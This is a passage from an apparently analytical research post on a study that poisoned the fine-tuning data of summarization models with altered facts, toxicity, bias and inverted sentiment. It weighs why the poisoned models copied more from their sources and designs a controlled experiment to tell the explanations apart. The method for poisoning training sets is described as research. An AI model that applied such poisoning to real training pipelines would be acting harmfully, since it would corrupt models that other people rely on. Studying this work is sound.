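If the size of the dataset caused the copying, a model fine-tuned on as many clean examples should copy just as much. In 2024, Thota and Nilizadeh fine-tuned both their clean and poisoned models on 2,000 examples, and the shift appeared only once 7.5% or 10% of the data was poisoned. Dataset size also can't explain why, in 2026, some poisons raised the score more than others.

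The poisoned models may have had twice as much training as the clean ones. In the 2024 procedure, the attacker first fine-tunes a model on clean data to estimate influence, then "fine-tunes the model on the poisoned dataset", and the second run may have started from the result of the first. The extra training could produce a constant difference between clean and poisoned models, but not one that begins at 7.5% poison.

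The 2026 data could help show whether small datasets cause copying. If they do, the rise in similarity scores should shrink as the dataset grows. Thota and Nilizadeh trained on sets of 2,000 to 30,000 examples but don't report the scores for each size.

None of the five explanations accounts well for the altered-facts result. The cause may be an unreported difference in training or decoding between the clean and poisoned models, which is at least as plausible as a cause nobody has thought of.

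### A controlled experiment

A fairly cheap experiment could distinguish the explanations. It would use 2,000 Multi-News examples and eight versions of the training set. One version is clean. The other seven each change the summaries of the same 200 examples, chosen at random:

- Four contain inverted sentiment, toxicity, altered facts and bias.
- One contains harmless rewrites, in which a language model rewords the summary without seeing the source or changing its meaning.
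- One contains random noise, in which each summary belongs to a different document.
- One contains the opening sentences of the source, copied word for word.

Five models would train on each version, with different random seeds but the same pretrained weights and number of steps. With T5-Small and one decoder-only model, that makes 80 runs. At eight examples per step, one pass through the data takes only 250 steps.

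The researchers would first measure the density of the altered training summaries. After training, they would generate summaries of new documents with both beam search and sampling, measure their density, novel three-word rate and similarity score, and record where in the source each copied span begins.

The researchers should feed every model the same held-out reference summaries, one token at a time, and compare the models' entropy at each position. If they measured entropy on each model's own output instead, it would fall as soon as the model started to copy, even if uncertainty had caused the copying.

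They could also examine the copying heads of the decoder-only model. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a suitable test. The test presents a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, it measures how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Each head's score is an average over 1,000 sequences and ranges from 0 to 1.

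The explanations predict different changes in density, relative to the clean models:

| Explanation | Altered facts | Harmless rewrites | Random noise | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited sentences score as copies | No rise | No rise | No rise | The similarity score rises, but density doesn't |
| Rewriting brings summaries closer to the source | No rise | Rise | No rise | The rewritten training summaries are denser than the originals |
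| Paraphrasing becomes uncertain | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Rise | Entropy rises on the fixed summaries, and copying rises more under beam search |
| Lead bias grows | Rise | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Copied spans come mostly from the opening |
| Small datasets cause copying | No rise | No rise | No rise | Clean models also copy more after fine-tuning, especially on small sets |

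Five seeds per group would be enough to detect a large effect. If density varies across models trained on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference in mean density between two groups of five has a standard error of about 0.32. A rise of 1 would be clear, but a rise of 0.5 would need more runs.

The models trained on copied openings are a useful benchmark. If training on 200 fully copied summaries raises the similarity score less than training on 200 summaries with one wrong fact each, the cause is probably the training or scoring procedure rather than the altered facts.
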